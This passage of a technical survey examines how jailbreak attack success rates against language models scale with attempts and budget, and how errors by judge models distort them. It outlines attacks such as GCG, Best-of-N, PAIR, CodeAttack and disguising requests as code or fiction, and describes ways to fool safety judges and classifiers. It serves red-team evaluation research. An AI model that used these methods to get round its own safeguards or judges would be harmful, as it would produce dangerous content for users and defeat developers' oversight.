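In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation for the exponential part. His main experiments used 400 requests from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, and added random noise to the models' input embeddings, with up to 10,000 noisy versions of each request. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, instead of settling at a fixed value. Making ten times as many attempts leaves about 79% of the unbroken requests unbroken if the exponent is 0.1, and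 1% if it is 2.

In Biroli's model, p is roughly log-normal across requests, so its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve. This makes very hard requests rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent keeps rising slowly with N.

He attributes the exponential part to the limited number of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and if the attack can break it at all, that request eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, which makes the curve exponential. The size of the set can greatly affect when this happens. In the Beta(0.5, 20) example, the hardest of 10 requests typically has a p of about 0.04%, so the curve becomes exponential at around 2,500 attempts. The hardest of 100 requests has a p of about 0.0004%, so it takes around 250,000 attempts.

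A larger request set can help separate the two explanations. With more requests, the exponential decline should begin at about the same number of attempts if p has a true floor, but later if the original set was too small. In Biroli's data, it began later as he included more requests. This is good evidence about his experiments, but it doesn't settle the question for Halder and colleagues, who used different attacks. A strong suffix could raise the success rate on every request enough for the hardest one to dominate the remaining failures within the attempt budget, even without a floor that would hold for new requests.

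Biroli also compared forecasts by fitting each method on up to 100 noisy versions of each request and predicting the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 versions. On two Qwen models, his model's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from the Beta distribution were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Under stricter judging, his model still did better than the Beta distribution and a simple power law.

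However, his fit for those forecasts used 300 responses to each of the 100 noisy versions, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts it predicted. The comparison is therefore more useful for testing the shape of the curve than for saving compute. The main judge was also unreliable. In a human audit, only 14% of the responses it flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. False positives accumulate with N, so the absolute success rates mean little, although the exponent also drifted under the HarmBench classifier.

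A rising exponent would help explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models with high attack success rates. SABER's small errors suggest that the choice between a Beta and a log-normal distribution may matter little over a tenfold range. The choice matters more over a hundredfold range, where a fixed power law will tend to make the model look safer than it is.

### Real ceilings and small budgets

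If some requests are truly unbreakable by the attack, extrapolation errs in the other direction. A Beta distribution with positive parameters has no requests at exactly zero, so it predicts that ASR@N eventually approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that puts a share π of requests at p = 0:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)}\right)$$

The success rate then levels off at 1 − π.

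Zhang and colleagues used this kind of model because many requests in their tests had no successes in 100 attempts. Their attack disguised each of 100 HarmBench requests as a coding task and sent the same text repeatedly. The safeguard, SAGE, instructs the target model to assess a request before answering it. A single attempt succeeded on 4.7% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.2% on Gemma-2-9B. With 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15%. (These counts include weak answers. On Llama, only 24 of the 67 broken requests produced an answer with operationally useful detail.)

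The extended model fitted these results poorly. At 100 attempts it gave 55%, 19% and 9%, well below the measured values. Even its predictions for 1,000 attempts, 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, were lower than the success rates measured at 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. Evaluators should also check how well a model fits before trusting its extrapolations, since a model that can't reproduce the data it was fitted to is unlikely to predict new data.

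A large number of unbroken requests doesn't by itself show that any are unbreakable (p = 0). In the Beta(0.5, 20) example, every request is breakable, yet 41% remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Suppose instead that 40% of requests are unbreakable and p is 4% for the rest. The success rate is then 2.4% after one attempt, 20% after 10 and 59% after 100, almost the same as in the Beta example. After 1,000 attempts it is 60%, compared with 86% in the Beta example.

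The number of successes on each request helps tell these cases apart. After 100 attempts, about 17% of requests in the Beta example have exactly one success, compared with only about 4% in the example with unbreakable requests. Many requests with a single success suggest that more attempts would break others. If nearly every broken request has several successes, a ceiling is more plausible, although the unbroken requests could still have a very small p.

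The SAGE results include both patterns. On Gemma, the attack broke 15 requests, with a median of one success each. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a new random seed, it broke 8, so the 15% was largely due to chance and a small budget. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack broke 22 requests, with a median of eight successes each, and the repeat broke 23. That looks more like a ceiling for this attack, at least over a few hundred attempts.

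Such a ceiling may disappear when the attack changes. Zhang and colleagues also tested LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that screens requests before the model sees them. When they repeated the same disguised text, 86 of the 100 requests never got past the classifier in 100 attempts, and 10 got past it every time. Repeating identical text rarely changed the classifier's decision. When they reworded the request before disguising it, the number of successful jailbreaks rose from 13 to 57. More attempts without rewording would probably have left the number near 13.

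The randomness can also come from the safeguard. SAGE makes the target model judge the request and answer it in one response, so each attempt samples a new judgment as well as a new answer. In a separate round of tests on Llama-3.1-8B, switching from random sampling to greedy decoding reduced broken requests from 59 to 16 with SAGE, but only from 96 to 83 without it.

This is why the share of individual attempts a safeguard stops can be misleading. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and LlamaGuard-3 stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against LlamaGuard-3. That difference is too small to rank the two safeguards, but SAGE's much better per-attempt rate gave it no visible advantage against a persistent attacker.

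Some plateaus in attack success come from the evaluation procedure. In the Best-of-N experiments, the search on a request ended when the automatic judge flagged a response as harmful. If a person later decided that the response was harmless, the request counted as a failure, even though the attack had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues give this as the reason for the apparent plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Resuming the search after each false positive would show whether attack success still levels off.

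### Forecasting the most effective prompts

ASR@N at large N depends mostly on the hardest requests. A developer may instead want to know whether any prompt users send will produce a particular kind of harmful answer, which depends on the most effective prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this second problem. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They estimated each query's probability of eliciting harmful information. In most experiments, they calculated the target model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling many responses.

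To forecast the highest probability among many queries, they convert each probability p to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that for large n

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx c\,\psi_n + d$$

where c and d are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

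The forecasts were for 10,000 to 90,000 queries and were based on tests with 100 to 1,000. For the specific harmful sentences, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability found. The method underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. In a smaller experiment that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases when some query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

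Deployment can be risky even if no single query is likely to work. If the model answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where pᵢ is the probability for query i. With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this is already 63%.

These forecasts are sensitive to chance because they rest on only ten queries. They also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adjust their prompts in response to the model. If an attacker finds a better way to write prompts, a forecast based on the old ones could be far too low.

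## Attack budgets and misleading comparisons

Most papers give one attack success rate (ASR) for each attack and model, measured after a fixed number of attempts or search steps. This is a single point on the curve of ASR against attempts or steps, so it doesn't show whether the ASR had levelled off. An attack that ends at 60% may have stayed there for the last 90 attempts or climbed from 50% in the last ten. In the second case, the attack was probably still improving when the evaluator stopped it.

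The stopping point can also determine which of two attacks looks stronger. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published attacks with equal limits on target calls, meaning responses from the model under attack. One of them, TAP, uses a language model to write a branching tree of candidate prompts and drop the weak ones. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

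The order also changed when they averaged results over five target models on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another public test set. The table shows four of the attacks.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
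| Rainbow Teaming (collects many kinds of prompt, then reuses what worked) | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |

Attacks that spread a request over several messages vary even more in how much they need a large budget. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, once with up to 50 exchanges per request and once with at most ten, fewer retries and no restarts. On GPT-5, ActorBreaker succeeded more often than Crescendo with the large budget (35.2% versus 24.1%) but less often with the small one (15.1% versus 24.8%). ActorBreaker can switch to a different approach when one fails, so limiting the number of exchanges hurts it more.

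*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer are based on success rates that are not comparable. Unequal attack budgets are one common reason.

### Reading a curve of success against budget

A curve of attack success rate (ASR) against budget can only rise or stay level, because a request still counts as broken after the first successful attack. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final ASR mostly reflects where the evaluator stopped, but a level curve is harder to interpret.

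The curve may look level only because of its scale. In the Beta(0.5, 20) example from the previous section, the ASR rises by about 0.7 percentage points between 900 and 1,000 attempts. That is 0.9% of its total rise since the first attempt, so the attack would count as converged under the 1% threshold that Pintor and colleagues used for image attacks. Yet the next 9,000 attempts add about 10 points. Comparing the ASR at 500 and 1,000 attempts shows more clearly that it is still rising, because that doubling adds nearly 6 points. A logarithmic budget axis makes such gains visible.

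A curve can also go flat because the attack runs out of new prompts. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, comes with eight handwritten templates. In tests on HarmBench by He and colleagues, the eight together succeeded on 95.5% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.5% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The target models used greedy decoding, so resending a template would have produced much the same response. The curve therefore stays flat from the eighth call onward. For the 16.5% of requests still unbroken on gpt-oss-120b, the evaluator knows only that these eight templates failed under greedy decoding. Another template, or the same eight with random sampling, might work.

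The range of budgets tested also matters. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimized GCG suffixes on a small Qwen model and sent them to a larger one. The success rate rose quickly and then leveled off at 15%, which they attribute to the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target, not to a lack of compute. But their search ran for at most ten GCG steps, compared with the usual 500, so the plateau is weak evidence about what a full-length search would find.

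### Dividing the budget between search and sampling

An attacker with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on improving the prompt or on drawing more answers to the prompts already found. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat this as an allocation problem. The attack runs for T steps and samples nₜ answers at step t, and its total cost must stay within a budget B:

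$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t^{\mathrm{opt}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n_t} C_{t,k}^{\mathrm{sample}}\right) \le B$$

C^opt is the compute needed for one step of prompt optimization, and C^sample is the compute needed to generate one answer. Standard GCG uses nearly all its compute on optimization, while Best-of-N uses all of its compute on generating answers.

On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes about 92 times as much compute as sampling one 256-token answer. A 250-step run therefore uses as much compute as sampling roughly 23,000 answers, and an evaluator who shortened it by two steps could sample about 184 more answers with the same total compute.

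Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four models, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were AutoDAN, PAIR, BEAST (which builds a suffix one token at a time), GCG, and a version of GCG that uses REINFORCE to optimize a judge's score. They saved the prompt from every step and sampled many answers to each, so they could work out afterward what any division of the budget between steps and samples would have achieved. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge and counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

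Sampling more answers per request raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points for the same compute, or matched the original attack's results with up to 100 times less. To match them with the least compute, an attacker would draw 100 to 200 answers per request, whereas most optimization-based attacks draw one. It made little difference whether the samples came at the end of the search or throughout it.

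The number of samples also affected which model looked safer.

| Model | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers | BEAST, 1 answer | BEAST, 50 answers | PAIR, 1 answer | PAIR, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 9% | 27% | 18% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 21% | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after starting to comply | 6% | 37% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 12% |

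Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer per request but less safe with 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma being more prone to rare but severe failures. The other attacks give that explanation only mixed support, since BEAST's success rate rose more on Llama 3.1. The reversal is also statistically weak. With 100 requests, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 6 points, assuming the two sets of results are independent, and the gaps are 7 and 8 points. The much larger changes between one answer and 50 are statistically more reliable.

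To see how far judge errors had inflated these rates, two people checked 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged and agreed with it on 59% of those from single greedy answers. They agreed on 54% where only one of the many answers to a request had been flagged. After a correction for such errors, GCG's success with 50 answers fell only slightly, from 73% to 70% on Gemma and from 65% to 62% on Llama 3.1, because most broken requests had several flagged answers. The correction will be too small if the judge tends to make the same mistake on every answer to a request. (The corrected rates for single answers are also higher than a precision of 59% implies, so the exact size of the correction is uncertain.)

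### When success rises but the prompts do not improve

A curve can rise because the search is making progress or simply because the attack has made more attempts. To separate the two effects, Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each step's prompt and compared that prompt's success rate with the first prompt's. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, produced consistently better prompts over time. AutoDAN's prompts improved only on the model with circuit breakers, and BEAST's only on Llama 3.1. On two of the models, AutoDAN's handwritten starting templates already worked so well that the search could improve on them only a little.

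This check helps judge convergence. If later prompts are no better than the first, running the attack for longer is an inefficient form of repeated sampling, and a plateau is weak evidence of what a working search could find.

A simpler check is to send the original request equally often without an attack. On Llama 3.1, unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time with 10 answers each and 44% with 100, so PAIR's 36% with 50 answers is not a clear improvement. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar experiment with 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B. According to a Qwen3 judge, none succeeded with one answer each, but half did with 100. One of the researchers read the answers and put the success rate with 100 answers at about 42%. An evaluator who compared an attack allowed 100 answers with a single plain request would credit the attack with the entire gain from repeated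 sampling.

Beyer and colleagues also examined how model responses changed during GCG's search. StrongREJECT's scores fell into roughly three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. Refusals became rarer as the search ran, but the harmful share of the remaining answers hardly changed on any of the four models except Llama 2.

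Zhu and colleagues also saw GCG replace refusals with useless answers, and attributed this to the target phrase. But Beyer and colleagues found almost the same pattern with the REINFORCE version, whose objective rewards harmful content, and changing its internal judge to StrongREJECT made no difference. They could not explain why. Once GCG has removed most refusals, further steps can improve little, so the remaining budget is probably better used for samples.

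### Compute, target calls or expert time

The unit used to measure a shared budget can also change how attacks rank. Suppose three attacks each break a hosted model with a single prompt. The first uses a suffix optimized for 250 GCG steps on an open model, the second uses a template that an expert spent a week writing, and the third copies a template from a website. They are equal in calls to the target, but the first needs by far the most compute and the second needs the most human work.

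Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for measuring attack budgets in compute, counted as floating-point operations. In classical security, engineers rate a system by the work needed to break it, and operation counts provide a similar measure for attacks on language models. The count does not depend on the hardware, and it puts gradient steps, attacker models and judges on one scale. Evaluators can convert it into energy or money later. Ehghaghi and colleagues use each attack's success curve to find the compute at which it first succeeds on half the requests.

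In their tests on the Qwen2.5 family, GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach that point on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model. An attack that picks handwritten templates at random needed only 2.8 times as much. They conclude that size protects models against GCG but does little against handwritten templates.

Most of the factor of 20 comes from measuring attacks by total compute. Each GCG step runs the target model more than a hundred times, so a step on a model 15 times as large takes about 15 times as much compute, even if the model is no harder to break. By that rough calculation, the attack needed only about a third more steps. But GCG's success after ten steps did fall from 99% to 73%, so some of the extra resistance is real. Beyer and colleagues remove the effect of size by dividing compute by the number of parameters when they compare models. That measure is better for judging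 whether a larger model's training made it more robust, while total compute better reflects what an attacker needs.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) also compare attacks by compute in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. They tested four types of attack and found that those in which a language model rewrites the prompt tended to use compute more efficiently than optimization-based ones. They fitted a saturating exponential to each curve of success against compute. This function always rises quickly and then levels off, so the fitted ceiling is not evidence that a larger budget would fail.

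He and colleagues argue for counting target calls instead. Every black-box attack must query its target, while only some use gradients or an attacker model. Outsiders can count calls exactly but can only guess how much compute a closed model uses. Providers also limit how many requests a user may send and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones, so attackers often run out of calls first. The protocol counts every response, including refusals, blocked responses and those from a warm-up phase, and counts each response in a batch separately.

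Counting only calls to the target model leaves out the attacker's own computing. The ReNeLLM attack, for example, rewrites a request and hides it inside another task. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed one target call per request but averaged 17.5 calls to its attacker model. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but averaged 7.1 attacker calls. He et al. therefore report attacker calls separately instead of adding them to target calls.

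Neither unit includes the human work of developing a method. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which counts the operations of every model an attack uses, points out that a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero operations. AutoDAN also relies on earlier human work, though to a lesser extent, because it starts from prompts that people wrote. He et al. likewise say that their protocol leaves out the work of developing templates by hand.

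The UK AI Security Institute compares systems by expert time. The argument for this measure is that skilled people are often the scarcest resource in an attack on a well-defended product, but hours are difficult to reproduce with different testers. A dollar figure can combine expert time with the other resources an attack uses, but it depends on the attacker's strategy. The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives separate dollar figures for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply first and one who runs the full test on every candidate.

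For an open-weight model, compute is usually the better primary unit of budget, because no provider can limit an attacker's calls. For a hosted model, it is better to count calls and the expert time spent on preparation. Adjusting the success rate for the budget is less helpful than plotting a curve of one against the other. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that reduces each success by up to 20% according to how many additional steps it took. An attack that breaks 80% of requests on the first try would score 0.8, and so would one that breaks every request but only on the last permitted step, whereas a curve would show the difference.

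### What to report

The full curve of success rate against budget for each attack and model is the most useful thing to publish, along with a baseline that uses the unmodified request and the same number of answers. Curves for different models can cross, just as curves for different attacks can. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Against PAIR, the original was more robust at small budgets, but the safety-trained version was more robust at larger ones. PAIR's final success rate was 98% on the original and 75% on the safety-trained version. Against GCG, the safety-trained version was less robust at every budget.

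A report also needs to describe how the attack uses its budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares an attack that rewrites requests with DeepInception, which wraps them in layers of fiction. When rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception had one answer, their success rates on the Vicuna model were 64% and 32%. When both were limited to five answers, DeepInception's rate was 66% and rewriting's was 16%. But the second comparison also cut rewriting from five searches to one, so it doesn't show how much the extra answers alone mattered.

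The stopping rule belongs in the report for a similar reason. If the search ends when a judge classifies a response as successful, that judge also determines which responses exist to check later. Saving every prompt and response, along with the budget used up to that point, lets others recompute the curve with a different limit or judge.

Evaluators should repeat the whole attack with several random seeds. Drawing 100 answers within one run is not a substitute, because all the answers depend on the same search. Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten seeds for every configuration. He and colleagues instead resampled the requests 2,000 times, which shows how much the curves depend on the choice of requests. They note that this leaves out the variation from rerunning the attacks and from the judge. That variation can be large enough to matter. In the *MT-JailBench* tests on GPT-4o, Crescendo's success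 rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget shrank. A smaller budget is unlikely to have helped, so the 5-point difference is probably mostly noise.

Tuning is the easiest part of an attack budget to leave out. When He and colleagues replaced AutoDAN's attacker model with another of similar size, the attack's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. An evaluator who tries both models and publishes only the better result has used about twice the stated budget. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even the best configuration fails on some requests where others succeed, and recommends reporting results across all the configurations tested. Evaluators testing their own safeguard may be tempted to tune the attack too little. A low ASR is more informative if they report how many settings they tried, on which requests, and whether they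 tuned the attack as much as the safeguard.

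## Errors made by judge models

Every success rate depends on a judge, and judges make two kinds of error. They flag some harmless responses as harmful (false positives), which can make a stalled attack seem to progress. A broken safeguard can also seem sound if the judge misses harmful responses (false negatives).

### How small error rates add up

False positives accumulate over repeated attempts just as they do over the steps of a search. Suppose a model refuses every attempt, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, with independent errors. After 1,000 attempts per request, the chance of at least one false flag is about 99%, so the evaluator would report that the attack had succeeded on nearly every request. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) the evaluator would report at three false-positive rates.

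| Attempts per request | Judge flags 0.5% of refusals | Judge flags 0.05% | Judge flags 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% | 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 10% |

Success curves produced only by a judge's false positives rise smoothly with more attempts, much like those of a working attack. To keep false successes to about 1% of requests at 1,000 attempts, the judge needs a false-positive rate of 0.001% per response. By the 3/n rule for zero observed events, confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 harmless responses judged without a single error.

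A constant false-positive rate also gives every request a minimum apparent chance of success. Halder and colleagues used a similar minimum, in the model itself, to explain why some attack curves become exponential. A minimum caused by the judge would produce the same shape, so the flagged responses are worth checking by hand before drawing conclusions about the model.

Judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for compliance, but many of their false positives come from more unusual harmless responses. In the Best-of-N experiments, Hughes and colleagues found that the judge sometimes flagged responses as harmful when the model had asked what the user wanted, treated the scrambled request as a puzzle to decode, or written fiction with no usable content.

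Repeated attempts reduce the effect of false negatives, as long as the judge doesn't miss the same kind of response every time. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts and the judge catches only 17% of the successes. After 100 attempts per request, the attack has succeeded on 63% of requests, but the judge reports 16%. After 1,000 attempts, the figures are nearly 100% and 82%. More attempts give the judge more chances to catch a success, but also more chances to wrongly flag a refusal as a success.

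### Keyword rules and the StrongREJECT rubric

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any response without one as a success, even if the response is nonsense. It can also miss real successes. The phrase list in *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) includes "never," "is not" and "dangerous," so a complete set of harmful instructions could count as a refusal because it contains a safety warning.

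Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how badly such rules perform. They collected 1,361 responses from four models under 17 jailbreak methods, had five people rate each one, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The keyword rule scored responses 0.48 too high on average. Its ranking of the jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank methods higher when people rated them less effective.

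They proposed a prompted judge instead, a general language model that grades responses according to written instructions. Their rubric asks whether the response refuses (r is 1 or 0), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). With the two ratings rescaled, the score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with no specific or convincing content. This judge's average error was 0.01, and its ranking had a 0.85 correlation with the human ranking. The HarmBench classifier, a language model fine-tuned to label responses as harmful or not, did about as well on both measures.

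*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of judge still matters. It compares eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests per model. The judges were a keyword rule, a trained classifier, and the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives averages over the three models for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric-based judge |
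|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Attacks that used low-resource languages, which have little training text (Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for example), ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 final responses from the Vicuna model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without any refusal phrase or help.

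The trained classifier scored the translation attack far higher than the rubric-based judge did and DeepInception far lower, so neither judge was consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses, so they can't tell which judge was right, except on the translations they read. The judges also sometimes scored different responses. When an attack produced several, the keyword rule counted a success if any of them passed, while the classifier scored only the one that a separate model picked. That selection may explain some of the gap between the judges' scores.

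### Precision and recall

A judge's errors can be described by its precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rate as harmful, and its recall, the share of harmful responses that it flags. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured both for the HarmBench classifier and three small language models prompted to grade, using 596 responses that three people had labeled.

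The last column below, derived from Gao's figures, shows the share of responses each judge flagged, compared with the 45% that people rated as harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

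The same responses would give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. A developer using Qwen2.5-3B could easily mistake a badly broken safeguard for a nearly perfect one.

The comparison favors the classifier, because its developers built this dataset to validate it. Gao did not tune the instructions for the prompted judges, and all three were small models, so their poor recall is weak evidence about how a large model with a well-tested rubric would perform.

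The prompted judges were also easy to mislead. Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of responses that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the prompted judges' verdicts but only 0.4% of the classifier's. Some models apologize before complying, and judges like these would often classify such answers as refusals.

Gao used GCG to optimize a short suffix against the classifier's weights and reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts within 50 steps. This weakness matters most for attacks that use the judge's score to guide their search.

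Text in a response can also raise a judge's score. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 ways to do this on prompted judges and found that the effect depended heavily on the judge's instructions and underlying model. They studied judges of translation, code and factual answers, so their results may not carry over to judges of harm.

### Near chance on flagged responses

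*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest human check of jailbreak judges covered here. The study tested five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were repeated direct requests, GCG, the REINFORCE version of GCG, PAIR, and Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request. A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored every response, and people then labeled only responses that scored above 0.5.

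The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and paid a labeling service to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. Labelers scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. They judged whether the model complied, regardless of whether its instructions would have worked. The researchers checked 90 assignments and agreed with the service's verdict 95% of the time.

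People rated 1,437 of the responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. The StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of these responses, so its precision in this collection was about 22%. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for the two groups, but its counts and its description of the ratings both show that most responses were rated harmless.)

The study then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. It used 2,746 responses, selected so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

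A different threshold would not have helped JailJudge much. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, its area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.48 for the REINFORCE attack to 0.64 for GCG. This area measures how often a judge scores a harmful response higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to responses that another judge had already flagged, which excludes nearly all plain refusals, the easiest responses to judge. This helps explain how the same HarmBench classifier reached 90% accuracy in Gao's test. If an attack produces 950 plain refusals and 50 ambiguous responses, a judge that gets all of the refusals and 55% of the ambiguous ones right is about 98% accurate overall. But all of its errors are on the responses that determine the attack success rate.

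People did not label any of the responses that StrongREJECT judged safe, so the study can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues also found that human raters judged responses from later stages of the attacks about as harmful as earlier ones, and that the judge models were no more accurate on them. The attacks may still have made progress, because an attack that turns more refusals into harmful answers is improving even if the average harm of the flagged responses stays the same. The result fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that the searches they studied mostly made refusals rarer and did little to make the remaining answers more harmful.

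### Correcting a success rate for precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao both recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{corrected}} \approx \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}} \times \text{precision}$$

In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest after it. A large correction is plausible for an attack that generates thousands of responses per request, but its exact size is uncertain because the formula combines a success rate measured per request with a precision measured per response.

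Multiplying the reported attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision can give a corrected ASR that is far off. Suppose a judge flags at least one response for each of 100 requests, so the reported ASR is 100%. For 80 of the requests, it flags ten responses each, two of which are harmful. For the other 20, it flags one harmless response each. The precision is 160 out of 820, or about 20%, so the corrected ASR is also about 20%, even though the attack produced harmful responses for 80% of the requests.

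The error can also go the other way. Suppose the judge flags 100 responses for each of ten requests, of which 90 per request are harmful, and one harmless response for each of the other 90 requests. The precision is 83%, but the true ASR is 10%. The formula works if the evaluator keeps one flagged response per request and measures precision on those.

Precision also changes with the attack. If α is the share of responses that are harmful, R is the judge's recall and f is its false-positive rate, then

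$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\alpha}{R\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)}$$

In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier flagged 52 of 326 harmless responses, a false positive rate (f) of 16%. With 45% of the responses harmful (α), its precision was 83.5%. With the same error rates and an α of 1%, precision would be about 6%. f would probably be lower for a weak attack, since it produces more plain refusals. Still, an evaluator can't take a precision from a published validation set and apply it to an attack that succeeds much less often.

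Multiplying by precision doesn't restore successes that the judge missed. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 8.4% of Gao's responses, which the correction lowers to 7.9%, even further from the true 45%. For individual responses, dividing by recall as well gives the right share:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{share flagged} \times \text{precision}}{R}$$

This requires an estimate of recall, which the evaluator can get only by having people read some of the responses that the judge did not flag.

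### Answers that only sound harmful

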